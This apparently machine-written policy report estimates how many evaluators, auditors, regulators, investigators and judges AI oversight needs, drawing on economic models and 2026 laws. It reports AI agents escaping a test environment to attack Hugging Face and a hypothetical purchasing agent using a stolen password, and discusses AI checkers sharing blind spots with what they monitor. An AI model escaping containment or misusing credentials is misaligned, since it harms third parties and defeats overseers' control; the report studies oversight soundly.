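# Demand for Human Oversight, Auditing and Regulatory Staff in a World with Transformative AI

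## The five oversight roles and what "demand" for them means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to test AI systems, check the companies that build them, enforce rules, investigate failures and decide who is accountable for them. A small number of specialists do this work now, mostly for a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nobody knows how many people the work will need once AI is far more capable and widespread, and those who have thought about it disagree on whether the number will rise or fall.

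This report considers a world with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. As of late 2026, AI has not done that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in the last twelve months, but human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant. The tools look weaker elsewhere. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from the companies' own data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

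Still, some of the work that oversight staff would do in such a world has already begun. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and outsiders had to piece together what had happened. Late 2026 therefore provides early evidence from real failures and investigations, at a time when few developers matter and most outside access is voluntary. A staffing ratio from this period could be too high or too low for a world with transformative AI, because better AI changes both the amount of work to check and the tools for checking it.

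Forecasts of when the capability will arrive differ by more than twenty years, partly because the forecasters are dating different things. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that at some point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a developer would rather keep its AI systems that do research than the best human researchers. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* also gives 2027 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals people at most intellectual work, though Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that a forecast without a definition cannot be graded. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now says 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI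 could arrive by 2028*, and Inc. Russia reports that his co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent. An expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May expects slower progress. Lee reports that its median date is 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90 per cent of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as they do. Recent experience supports the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and AI experts were too slow and company leaders slightly too fast. Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the same period, because by his figures performance on real tasks is falling further behind the forecasts each month. All these dates are for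 a capability, and the economic change that makes AI transformative could come a good deal later.

### The five roles

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, typically by giving it questions or staged situations and studying its responses. An audit, following *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard, using non-public information. For example, an evaluation might show that a model can break into a server, while an audit would check whether the developer's alarm for break-ins works and whether anyone responds to it at night.

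Institute staff work for an AI safety or security institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and advises the state, usually without power to enforce rules. These institutes need machine-learning engineers who can build tests, and specialists in dangerous subjects such as hacking or biology. The institutes rely on persuasion, which can be enough. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems before release and that the developers then dealt with them. But this works only if the developer is willing to hand over the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described the American institute's early work as mostly evaluations done in partnership with the companies.

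Third-party auditors belong to organisations outside both the developer and the government. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to describe how much an auditor can vouch for. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company supplies and can speak mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor has examined the whole organisation and can rule out deception on any point that matters. They regard the first level as the peak of current practice, the top two as not yet feasible, and each higher level as slower and more expensive, so the choice of level affects how many auditors the world needs. The job requires both knowledge of AI testing, security and corporate governance and independence from the company, which are hard to combine. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model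 is safe* that people with the expertise will probably have had contact with the industry during their careers.

Some auditors now work as embedded evaluators, inside a developer and with continuing access to its systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that incidents like the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development than the finished model that outsiders used to receive, so no test of that model could have caught them. Whether or not they are embedded, auditors have only the powers their contract gives them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with its terms, which allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and the terms allowed METR to tell readers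 that it had.

Regulators apply binding rules. They can demand documents from an unwilling company and penalise a breach, so they need lawyers, as well as technical staff who can judge whether a company's risk assessment is any good. In the European Union, much of the work falls to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Caputo explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and that the Commission can decide which models fall under those duties. In early 2025, Caputo wondered how the Office would spread its scarce resources over such a wide field.

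An incident investigator starts from the harm and works backwards through logs, code and interviews. Aviation has standing agencies for this work, but AI investigators have so far worked by invitation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that after the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI for two days, later extended to six. They had so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

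Judges of AI conduct, who may be court judges, juries or arbitrators, decide whether an AI system's behaviour, or its developer's, broke a legal duty and what the remedy should be. They don't need to know how to build tests, but they must be able to weigh conflicting expert evidence about a technology that is a few months old. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major laboratory has identified. The state is seeking damages and an order to stop the conduct. A court can grant both, whereas METR, after its six days on site, could only publish its findings.

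### One failure, followed through all five

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that buys medicines for hospitals. One hospital asks it to obtain a scarce anaesthetic. The agent finds a wholesaler's password in an old email, logs in and moves the hospital to the front of the queue. A second hospital runs out and postpones operations for two days.

Institute staff had found the problem months before the sale. In some runs of a staged test, the model used stray passwords, and the staff told the developer and their minister. Their role ended there because they could not hold back the release. The auditor had examined the developer's claim that its monitoring catches every unauthorised login within an hour. Working inside the company, she found that the monitoring covered the developer's own machines but not agents working for customers. She published a qualified opinion, which the developer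 was free to ignore.

After the shortage, an investigator works out what happened, including which email and password were involved and why there was no alert. His report explains the causes but does not assign blame. The regulator uses it to decide whether the developer broke a rule, for instance by failing to act on a known risk, and can fine the company or order the agent off the market. Because none of this compensates the second hospital, it sues, and a judge decides whether the developer, the first hospital or the wholesaler that was careless with its password must pay.

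The same people sometimes fill more than one role. METR's staff have acted as investigators at OpenAI and as auditors at Anthropic within the same half-year, and California's attorney general ran his own investigation before he became the plaintiff. Counting posts role by role will therefore count some people twice.

### Three meanings of demand

People who say that AI oversight is short of staff may have any of three kinds of demand in mind. The first is the hours that an adequate safety check would take, whoever pays for them. The second is the hours that a statute or court order requires. The third is the posts that a company, government or donor actually funds.

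The gap between the first and the last can be measured in one case from 2026. Under AEF-1, a common standard adopted by several evaluation organisations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR found that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five days for the model Astra and cut its plans to fit, but received four, a fifth of the 20 in the standard. That standard deserves some caution because evaluators have an interest in long engagements, but no neutral body has set a better one.

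Legal demand depends on when laws take effect. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required third-party evaluations. Illinois has had a statute on the books since July, but its audit requirement does not begin until 1 January 2028. From then, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits. Legal demand will jump on that date even if the models are no more dangerous than the day before. How many hours of work this adds depends on how thorough an audit must be to satisfy the statute.

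Companies also pay for oversight, or at least give outside evaluators access, without any legal duty to do so. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months, or two full-time equivalents (two people working full time for a year). Brundage and colleagues think insurers and government buyers could create more paid demand of this kind by asking for audits before they cover or purchase a system. However, companies can withdraw what they offer voluntarily, and the existence of a voluntary post is weak evidence of what safety would require.

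### Three expectations

Many people expect demand to grow because AI produces more to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling, but human time limits how far the cost of verification (checking that an AI system's work is correct, safe and as claimed) can fall, so people who can verify become the scarce input. Inc. Russia describes a similar effect in science, where faster theoretical work gives researchers more and more results to check and interpret.

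Others expect demand to shrink because AI will do the checking. Brundage and colleagues hold a mild version of this view. They want auditors to automate procedures wherever feasible and expect some costs to fall, though never to zero. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues implies a stronger version, since AI that can automate all white-collar work can presumably automate an auditor's, but they don't draw that conclusion themselves and call for a pause in development. A recent example from mathematics suggests how AI might reduce the need for human checkers. In November an Anthropic employee working with Claude published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, in more than 17 million lines of a language that software can check. Inc. Russia reports that one MIT specialist completed a series of independent technical checks within a week. No team of people could have read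 those lines in that time. But mathematicians don't yet understand the result, and few questions about an AI agent's conduct come in a form that software can settle.

The dispute between these two camps is about a product. Let *V* be the volume of AI work that needs checking, *h* the hours a person would take over each unit, and *a* the automation share, the fraction of those hours that AI can take over at acceptable quality. Human hours are then

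*H* = *V* × *h* × (1 − *a*).

If *V* grows tenfold from a point where people did all the checking, and *h* stays constant, human hours double at an automation share of 80 per cent, return to their starting level at 90 per cent, and fall to half that level at 95 per cent. A few percentage points can therefore determine whether the profession grows or shrinks, so much depends on how "acceptable quality" is defined. Catalini and colleagues suspect that high shares will be partly illusory, because an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks.

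Others argue that access, independence and the power to compel changes matter more than headcount. More than a hundred people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators have no ownership ties to the company, no pay tied to results, full editorial control and protection from interference. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers cannot change how companies behave without other tools. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI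 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four outside organisations in OpenAI's new programme seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Adding evaluators on the same terms would not give them access to those messages. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen.

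Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs takes the opposite view in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says of METR's team at Anthropic, and he points to the large resident teams that examine big banks. His argument is a problem for anyone who would prioritize access over the number of evaluators, because evaluators who can see everything an employee sees have more to read. On this account, better access means more people are needed to use it.

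## Economic theory: when more AI means more human checkers

Krell's argument that evaluators with better access have more to read is a small case of a familiar economic idea. When one step of production becomes very cheap, the steps that stay expensive limit output, and people who can do those steps become more valuable. Catalini, Hui and Wu apply this idea to checking AI's work. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes their study as a working paper, and they have postponed the full formal treatment of several parts that matter here, including the use of AI to check AI. Their model is still explicit enough to show which assumptions the conclusion needs.

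### Two costs and four kinds of work

Catalini and colleagues start from a long list of tasks and give each one two costs. The cost to automate is what it takes for AI to do the task. It falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and it is higher for tasks where success depends on many subtle variables. The cost to verify is what it takes for a person to establish that the result is right:

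cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*.

Here *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time before the truth about an outcome emerges, and *S* is the expert's stock of experience. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor in a start-up may wait years to learn whether the investment was sound. The wait counts as a cost even if nobody is working, because whoever approved the result remains answerable for it. Experience lowers the cost, since an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. But experienced people also charge more, and if wages rise faster than experience, hiring a more experienced expert makes the check more expensive.

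A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than paying a person to do it. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety. These two thresholds sort all work into four regimes. The table uses invented numbers for an economy with 100 tasks.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: 40 | Runaway risk zone: 30 |
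| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: 10 | Pure tacit zone: 20 |

Catalini and colleagues worry about the runaway risk zone, where firms have a reason to let AI do the work but no affordable way to check whether it did the work properly. They track the danger with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In the invented economy, the gap is 70 − 50 = 20 tasks, which is lower than the 30 tasks actually at risk because people still do ten of the checkable tasks. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can even be negative and that the risk comes from the unchecked tasks.

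As computing power grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Nothing comparable moves them from right to left, because computing power lowers the cost to automate but does not appear in the basic formula for the cost to verify. The widening gap therefore follows largely from how Catalini and colleagues defined the two costs. They justify the assumption mainly on the grounds that people have limited hours and learn slowly, and they allow for monitoring tools that shorten the time before the true outcome is known. But the derivation will not persuade someone who expects AI to reduce the cost of checking work as fast as it reduces the cost of doing it.

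The model also defines human checking narrowly, as whatever checking cannot be reduced to a measurement. Once a check can be measured, for example by an automated software test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution. By definition, then, AI cannot take over human checking, although the amount of it can shrink to very little. Human checkers in this model could therefore be scarce and well paid without being numerous.

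A need for checkers also doesn't guarantee that anyone will hire them. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to pay for experts in fields like healthcare, finance and defence, where failures are expensive for the firm. They expect firms to go ahead without expert checks where the harm is spread across people outside the firm and enforcement is weak. The hours of checking needed for safety could therefore rise steeply while the number of funded posts barely changes.

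### Why the human in the loop may not last

Many companies promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning AI does the work and a person approves it. Catalini and colleagues call this unstable because automation erodes the expertise the arrangement depends on.

One reason is what they call the missing junior loop. People learn to check work by doing that work, and they lose the skill if they stop. In the simplest version of the model, the long-run stock of experience equals the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If that time halves, the stock eventually halves too, and at an unchanged wage the cost to verify doubles. For example, a junior auditor who spends two years comparing access logs learns to recognize a suspicious one. A firm that gives the logs to AI saves her salary now but may lack a senior auditor ten years later.

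Evidence that this has begun is mixed. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, cites a fall of about 16 per cent in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. However, Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, notes that other researchers found the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrinks sharply once they account for remote work. His own comparison of younger and older workers found no effect, though it would have missed people who were never hired. In Gan's model, the number of senior checkers stays the same until the missing recruits would have become senior, and half of the eventual decline then takes about another 21 years under his illustrative assumptions. If the faster forecasts of transformative AI are right, demand for checkers will change well before this shortage of replacements takes full effect.

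Catalini and colleagues call their other mechanism the codifier's curse. When an expert corrects an AI system's output, the correction can become training data for the next system. For example, an AI auditor can learn from a human auditor's written explanation of why a risk assessment is inadequate. The human auditor gains little by refusing the work, because another auditor with similar knowledge will probably accept the fee. The codifier's curse reduces demand for checkers, while the missing junior loop reduces supply, so their effects could partly cancel out.

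People also have to keep working on alignment, meaning how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intended. In the model, alignment decays as the measurability gap widens, and human effort restores it. The equations imply that if the gap doubles, people must spend twice as much time steering and checking AI to keep alignment at the same level. Catalini and colleagues propose better monitoring tools, stronger liability for failures, and simulated practice to replace lost junior work. But they concede that simulation can only help so much, because AI can learn any task that people can simulate perfectly.

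### From scarcity to headcount

None of this yields a number of people. To get one, take the formula for human hours from the previous section and divide by the hours one person works:

people needed = *V* × *h* × (1 − *a*) / *H*.

*V* is now the number of oversight tasks per year, and *H* is one person's working hours per year rather than total human hours.

In an illustrative case, auditors carry out 72 audits a year, each taking 2,000 hours, and one person works 1,600 hours a year. Without automation, the work needs 72 × 2,000 / 1,600 = 90 people. The number of audits then grows tenfold, to 720. If AI takes over 80 per cent of the hours, the work needs 180 people, twice as many as before. If AI takes over 95 per cent instead, it needs 45.

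The break-even follows directly. If volume grows *g*-fold and the hours per task stay the same, the new headcount is *g* × (1 − *a*) times the old one. That is less than the old headcount only if

*a* > 1 − 1/*g*.

AI has to take over more than half of the hours before the workforce shrinks if volume doubles, and more than 99 per cent if volume grows a hundredfold. The threshold is higher if AI is already doing some of the work at the start. If AI does half the hours today and volume then grows tenfold, the threshold is 95 per cent instead of 90.

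The hours per task may change, however. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), thorough testing of agents that act over many steps costs substantially more than testing systems that give a single response. If each audit took twice as much work, 720 audits at an automation share of 95 per cent would need 90 people, the same number as at the start. Hours per task can also fall because checkers are overloaded. Gan studied ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where the number of reviews per paper has stayed at about four since 2021 while submissions have grown. Since 2022, the reviews have become shorter and the reviewers less confident, which a count of completed reviews would not show.

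*V* is also easy to overestimate, because AI output and the number of oversight tasks can grow at very different rates. Catalini and colleagues expect checkers to resort to sampling. A random sample of 1,000 transactions gives about as good an estimate of the error rate among a billion transactions as among a million, so the checkers' work need not grow with the total. Sampling is much less useful for rare disasters, which a sample will probably miss. Each oversight role also has its own *g*, because the number of audits depends on how many developers there are and how often they must be audited, while judges' work depends on how many disputes reach them.

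If too few people are available, some of the checking doesn't get done. Gan has a formula for the share that does. In the example, if 720 audits at an automation share of 80 per cent need 180 people and only 90 are available, AI does its 80 per cent and people do half of the remaining 20, so 90 per cent of the checking gets done. The missing 10 per cent may matter more than its size suggests, because it is all work that AI could not do. In Gan's model, extra volume is harmless only where AI can do all the checking.

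### Can AI check AI?

Those who expect fewer human checkers argue, with good reason, that confirming an answer is often much easier than finding it. Catalini and colleagues accept this for protein structures and mathematical proofs, where people can establish that a result is correct without understanding how AI reached it. Some oversight work is similar. For example, an auditor can stage a break-in to see whether a developer's alarm detects it. With enough such tests, AI could take over most of the hours spent on oversight.

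Other oversight questions, such as whether a developer's risk assessment overlooked something important, may take years to settle. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also argues that reviewing an agent's outputs alone does not reliably catch errors. A hospital's AI purchasing agent might use a stolen password and still deliver the right medicine at the right price, so a check has to cover its steps as well as the delivery. That makes checking more expensive, but it doesn't prove that a person has to do it.

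In an extension of their model, Catalini and colleagues let firms choose between human and AI checkers. The cost of AI checking falls towards zero as computing power grows, so firms increasingly choose it. Catalini and colleagues regard this as a false economy, because systems that learned from similar data tend to miss the same errors. They model this risk as a "correlation penalty", which makes alignment decay faster when AI does the checking. They assume that the penalty is large but do not estimate it.

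Research on language models supports the direction of that assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. One analysis of more than 350 models, cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, they would match by chance a third of the time. Some of the excess may arise because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

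Using a different kind of AI may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge and found that their errors were also correlated, so combining them brought only small gains. Its data could not separate shared blind spots from other causes of the correlation, such as disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

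A second checker helps less when it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Suppose that one AI checker misses 10 per cent of serious faults. A second checker with the same miss rate and independent errors would reduce the share that both miss to 1 per cent. If the second checker instead misses six in ten of the faults that the first one missed, that share is 6 per cent. Shared errors therefore lower the automation share that an auditor can justify, but not to zero. Human checkers with the same training also share errors, so realistic combinations of people and AI should be compared with realistic teams of people. *When Does a Second Model Help?* also cites a finding that stronger models criticise weaker ones better. This is encouraging for older systems, but the newest frontier model may have no stronger model to check it.

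Someone must also vouch for the AI checker. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), what an AI judge sees depends on who built the check. If a developer builds the checker and decides which logs it receives, a clean result may be weak evidence about the logs it didn't receive. An outsider can test the checker by planting known faults and counting how many it finds, which takes skilled people. However, the amount of testing depends mainly on how many checkers are in use and how often they change. A well-tested checker could serve hundreds of audits, so this objection shows that some human experts are needed, but not that their number must grow with the volume of AI work. A blind spot in such a widely used checker could also affect every audit that relies on it.

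### Work that needs an accountable person

The arguments so far depend on what AI can do, and Catalini himself doubts that human judgment will stay safe from automation. In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, he calls appeals to taste and judgment "mostly cope" and predicts that machines will match human intuition about the unknown in less than a decade. Even if he is right, some decisions may still require a person because others need someone to hold responsible.

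An AI system cannot lose a licence, go to prison or face voters. When a regulator orders a company to withdraw a product, the company can ask who made the decision and under what authority, and it can appeal. A judge's ruling has force partly because the losing side accepts the court's right to decide. Even a flawless AI system would not have that right unless a society chose to give it. Similarly, Catalini told Farsight that he expects people in politics to keep weighing the trade-offs and taking responsibility for the result.

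Gan includes this idea in his model as an "oversight residual", a fraction of evaluation work that stays human however capable AI becomes. He argues that people cannot fully delegate certification, liability and responsibility for a judgment, but he assumes the residual exists and does not test it with his data. If he is right and, say, 5 per cent of audit hours must stay human, the automation share can never exceed 95 per cent. Once volume has grown more than twentyfold, the work then needs more people than it did before automation. In the example above, a hundredfold increase to 7,200 audits would need 450 people, five times the original 90.

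That result depends on accountability taking up a constant share of the hours. A law might require only a signature, and one person can sign many reports. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using automated monitoring to direct human attention to the cases that need it, and leaving the verdict to a named person. It also warns that a human approval step does not show how deeply anyone reviewed the work. A rule that requires only a human signature could preserve few jobs and very little checking.

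Liability doesn't necessarily create human jobs either. Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to specialise in insuring what AI does, with enough capital to pay when it fails. An injured customer can then get compensation without any person having reviewed the decision. The insurer will hire human checkers only if they reduce its losses more cheaply than AI does. The argument from accountability is therefore strongest for judges and for regulators who use state power. It is weaker for auditors, because an audit may need their signature but does not need most of their hours. It is weakest for the routine testing done by institute staff and investigators, where others mainly need accurate findings.

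### Where economists disagree

The main economic disagreement is about whether any essential work will still require people. According to Catalini and colleagues' summary of his 2025 paper, Pascual Restrepo expects AI eventually to do every task that economic growth depends on. People would still earn wages, and total wages would be no lower than before AGI, but labour's share of the economy would approach zero. Catalini and colleagues reply that growth would then include much output that nobody has properly checked. Their reply holds only if AI cannot learn to do the checking well enough, which is the point in dispute.

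According to the same account, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53 per cent, because many tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success. This suggests that the amount of AI work to check would grow slowly. But checking often lacks an objective measure of success too, so the same reasoning suggests that only a small share of it would be automated, and the number of checkers could rise modestly even without an AI boom.

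Ajay Agrawal and colleagues expect flexible human judgment to become more valuable as AI tools improve, which makes full automation less likely. Catalini and colleagues think this advantage will keep shrinking as AI learns from recorded expertise. They agree with Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti that a few hard-to-automate tasks, or "weak links", can hold back a whole economy, and they regard human checking as the last of these. But the last weak link may employ few people. Catalini, a leading proponent of the view that checking is scarce, told Farsight that far fewer individuals will be needed to match the output of an entire team, so he does not predict that the workforce as a whole will grow.

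Gan comes closest to providing an outside test. He scored more than 19,000 task descriptions by how much they involve producing something rather than judging it. White-collar occupations with more production work had slower employment growth in every period he studied since 2012. This pattern fits a gradual shift towards checking, but it is weak evidence of AI's effects because it began long before generative AI and shows no break after 2022. Gan also finds that financial examiners do a lot of judging and that AI is already relatively capable of doing their work. They are among the closest existing counterparts to AI regulators, so their employment over the next few years may be more informative than another model.

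Theory cannot supply the values of *g* and *a*. Growth in volume depends on how many AI systems people deploy, how often the law requires a check and how many failures lead to an investigation. The automation share has to be measured in experiments on real oversight work, and the faster volume grows, the more precise those experiments must be. If volume grows a hundredfold, an automation share of 98 per cent doubles the workforce, while a share of 99.5 per cent halves it.

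## Laws and pledges: the oversight work already required

How often people must check an AI system depends partly on the law, and several governments have started to set requirements. A statute can set the task, the interval and the starting date, which makes it firmer evidence of demand than a forecast. Statutes rarely set the number of people, so that has to be estimated from the work they require.

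### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has sole authority to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems built for particular uses (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act let it demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. To check developers' risk assessments, the AI Office needs regulators who can repeat an evaluation as well as read one. This work is continuous and funded from the EU's budget, but the Act doesn't set a number of evaluations per year, so the size of the Office's staff will limit how many it does.

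High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, need two other kinds of checker. Notified bodies, which are independent of the provider, examine systems before they go on sale. Market surveillance authorities check systems already on sale, and can request documents, run their own evaluations and impose fines. Notified bodies will have less work than one might expect from the number of high-risk systems, because Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses.

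None of these high-risk checks is compulsory yet. Most of the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the digital omnibus took effect and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That removed at least sixteen months of legal demand. Some countries may not have been ready anyway. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but Marcelin found only eight of 27 on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. (A country could have named its authority without appearing on the list.)

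The Commission's draft of the omnibus also proposed that the AI Office supervise AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, as well as systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This would shift staff hours from national regulators to the AI Office. It could also reduce the total hours needed, since 27 countries would no longer each need specialists for the same few companies.

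### Three American states and one template

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template shared by California, New York and Illinois. Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and state officials handle the reports. Connecticut's law is narrower. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes it as focused on whistleblowers and reporting within companies.

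California's version, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high bar for a reportable incident. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to cases where a developer loses control of its AI, as in the summer's attacks by AI agents. A wider definition would give officials more reports to read.

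New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced a regulatory office within the state's Department of Financial Services that would assess large frontier developers and report annually. Illinois, unlike New York and California, requires annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

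The Illinois act, SB 315, creates work in two stages. From January 2027, developers must send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), they must also report critical incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The deadline applies to the developer, but the report is of little use unless someone competent reads it promptly. Keeping one such person on duty at all hours takes between five and six people (8,760 hours in a year divided by 1,600 working hours per person), even in a year without incidents, though an on-call rota would need fewer.

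The audits follow in January 2028. They recur every year and examine whether the developer complies with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer hires the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. Suppose the act covers ten developers. If two auditors spend 20 business days on each, the minimum that the AEF-1 standard often expects for an evaluation, the audits take 400 person-days a year, or two full-time equivalents. If each audit instead takes a team like the one Apollo Research is sending to OpenAI, six people for four months, they take 20 full-time equivalents. The law could therefore create two jobs or 20, depending on what counts as an adequate audit, but either number is small.

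According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers write their own safety frameworks and update them annually. This gives them some influence over how much work auditors have, since a framework with few commitments leaves little to check.

### California's verifiers

California has instead set out who is fit to audit AI before requiring anyone to commission an audit. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, creates a status called independent verification organisation for auditors who have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports.

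Most of the compulsory work falls on regulators. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for approving verifiers and the procedures for suspending them. The agency must also convene working groups, report their findings to the legislature and review the criteria regularly. Newsom's September order shortened the timetable. It requires the agency to publish the application requirements and criteria by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

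The act provides no funding for this work. Earlier drafts would have created a commission that could charge verifiers fees to cover its costs (bill history in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The final version gives the work to an existing agency and drops the fees, so staffing depends on the state budget.

SB 813 requires auditors only to report annually on their methods, funding and governance, starting at least a year after the state approves them. The act explicitly does not oblige any developer to hire an auditor, and the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Developers may pay market rates for an audit, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The legislature also removed one incentive to get an audit. Under the original bill, a developer sued for harm would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if its model was certified. Under the final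 act, a court treats the audit as relevant but not conclusive. This change probably means fewer audits and more work for judges, who must decide how much weight to give each one.

Newsom also asked whether the state should go further. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the options he put forward, including a requirement that frontier developers embed a verification organisation in their labs. Outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on the answer. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November.

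California's proposal favours continuous oversight. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would turn state standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) specifies that testing would run through training, development and deployment, and that the state would set the baseline standards. This would fix two weaknesses of a yearly compliance audit, because verifiers could catch problems that arise long before release and a developer could no longer shorten the audit by promising less. It would also require many more hours of work, since ongoing assessment occupies people all year.

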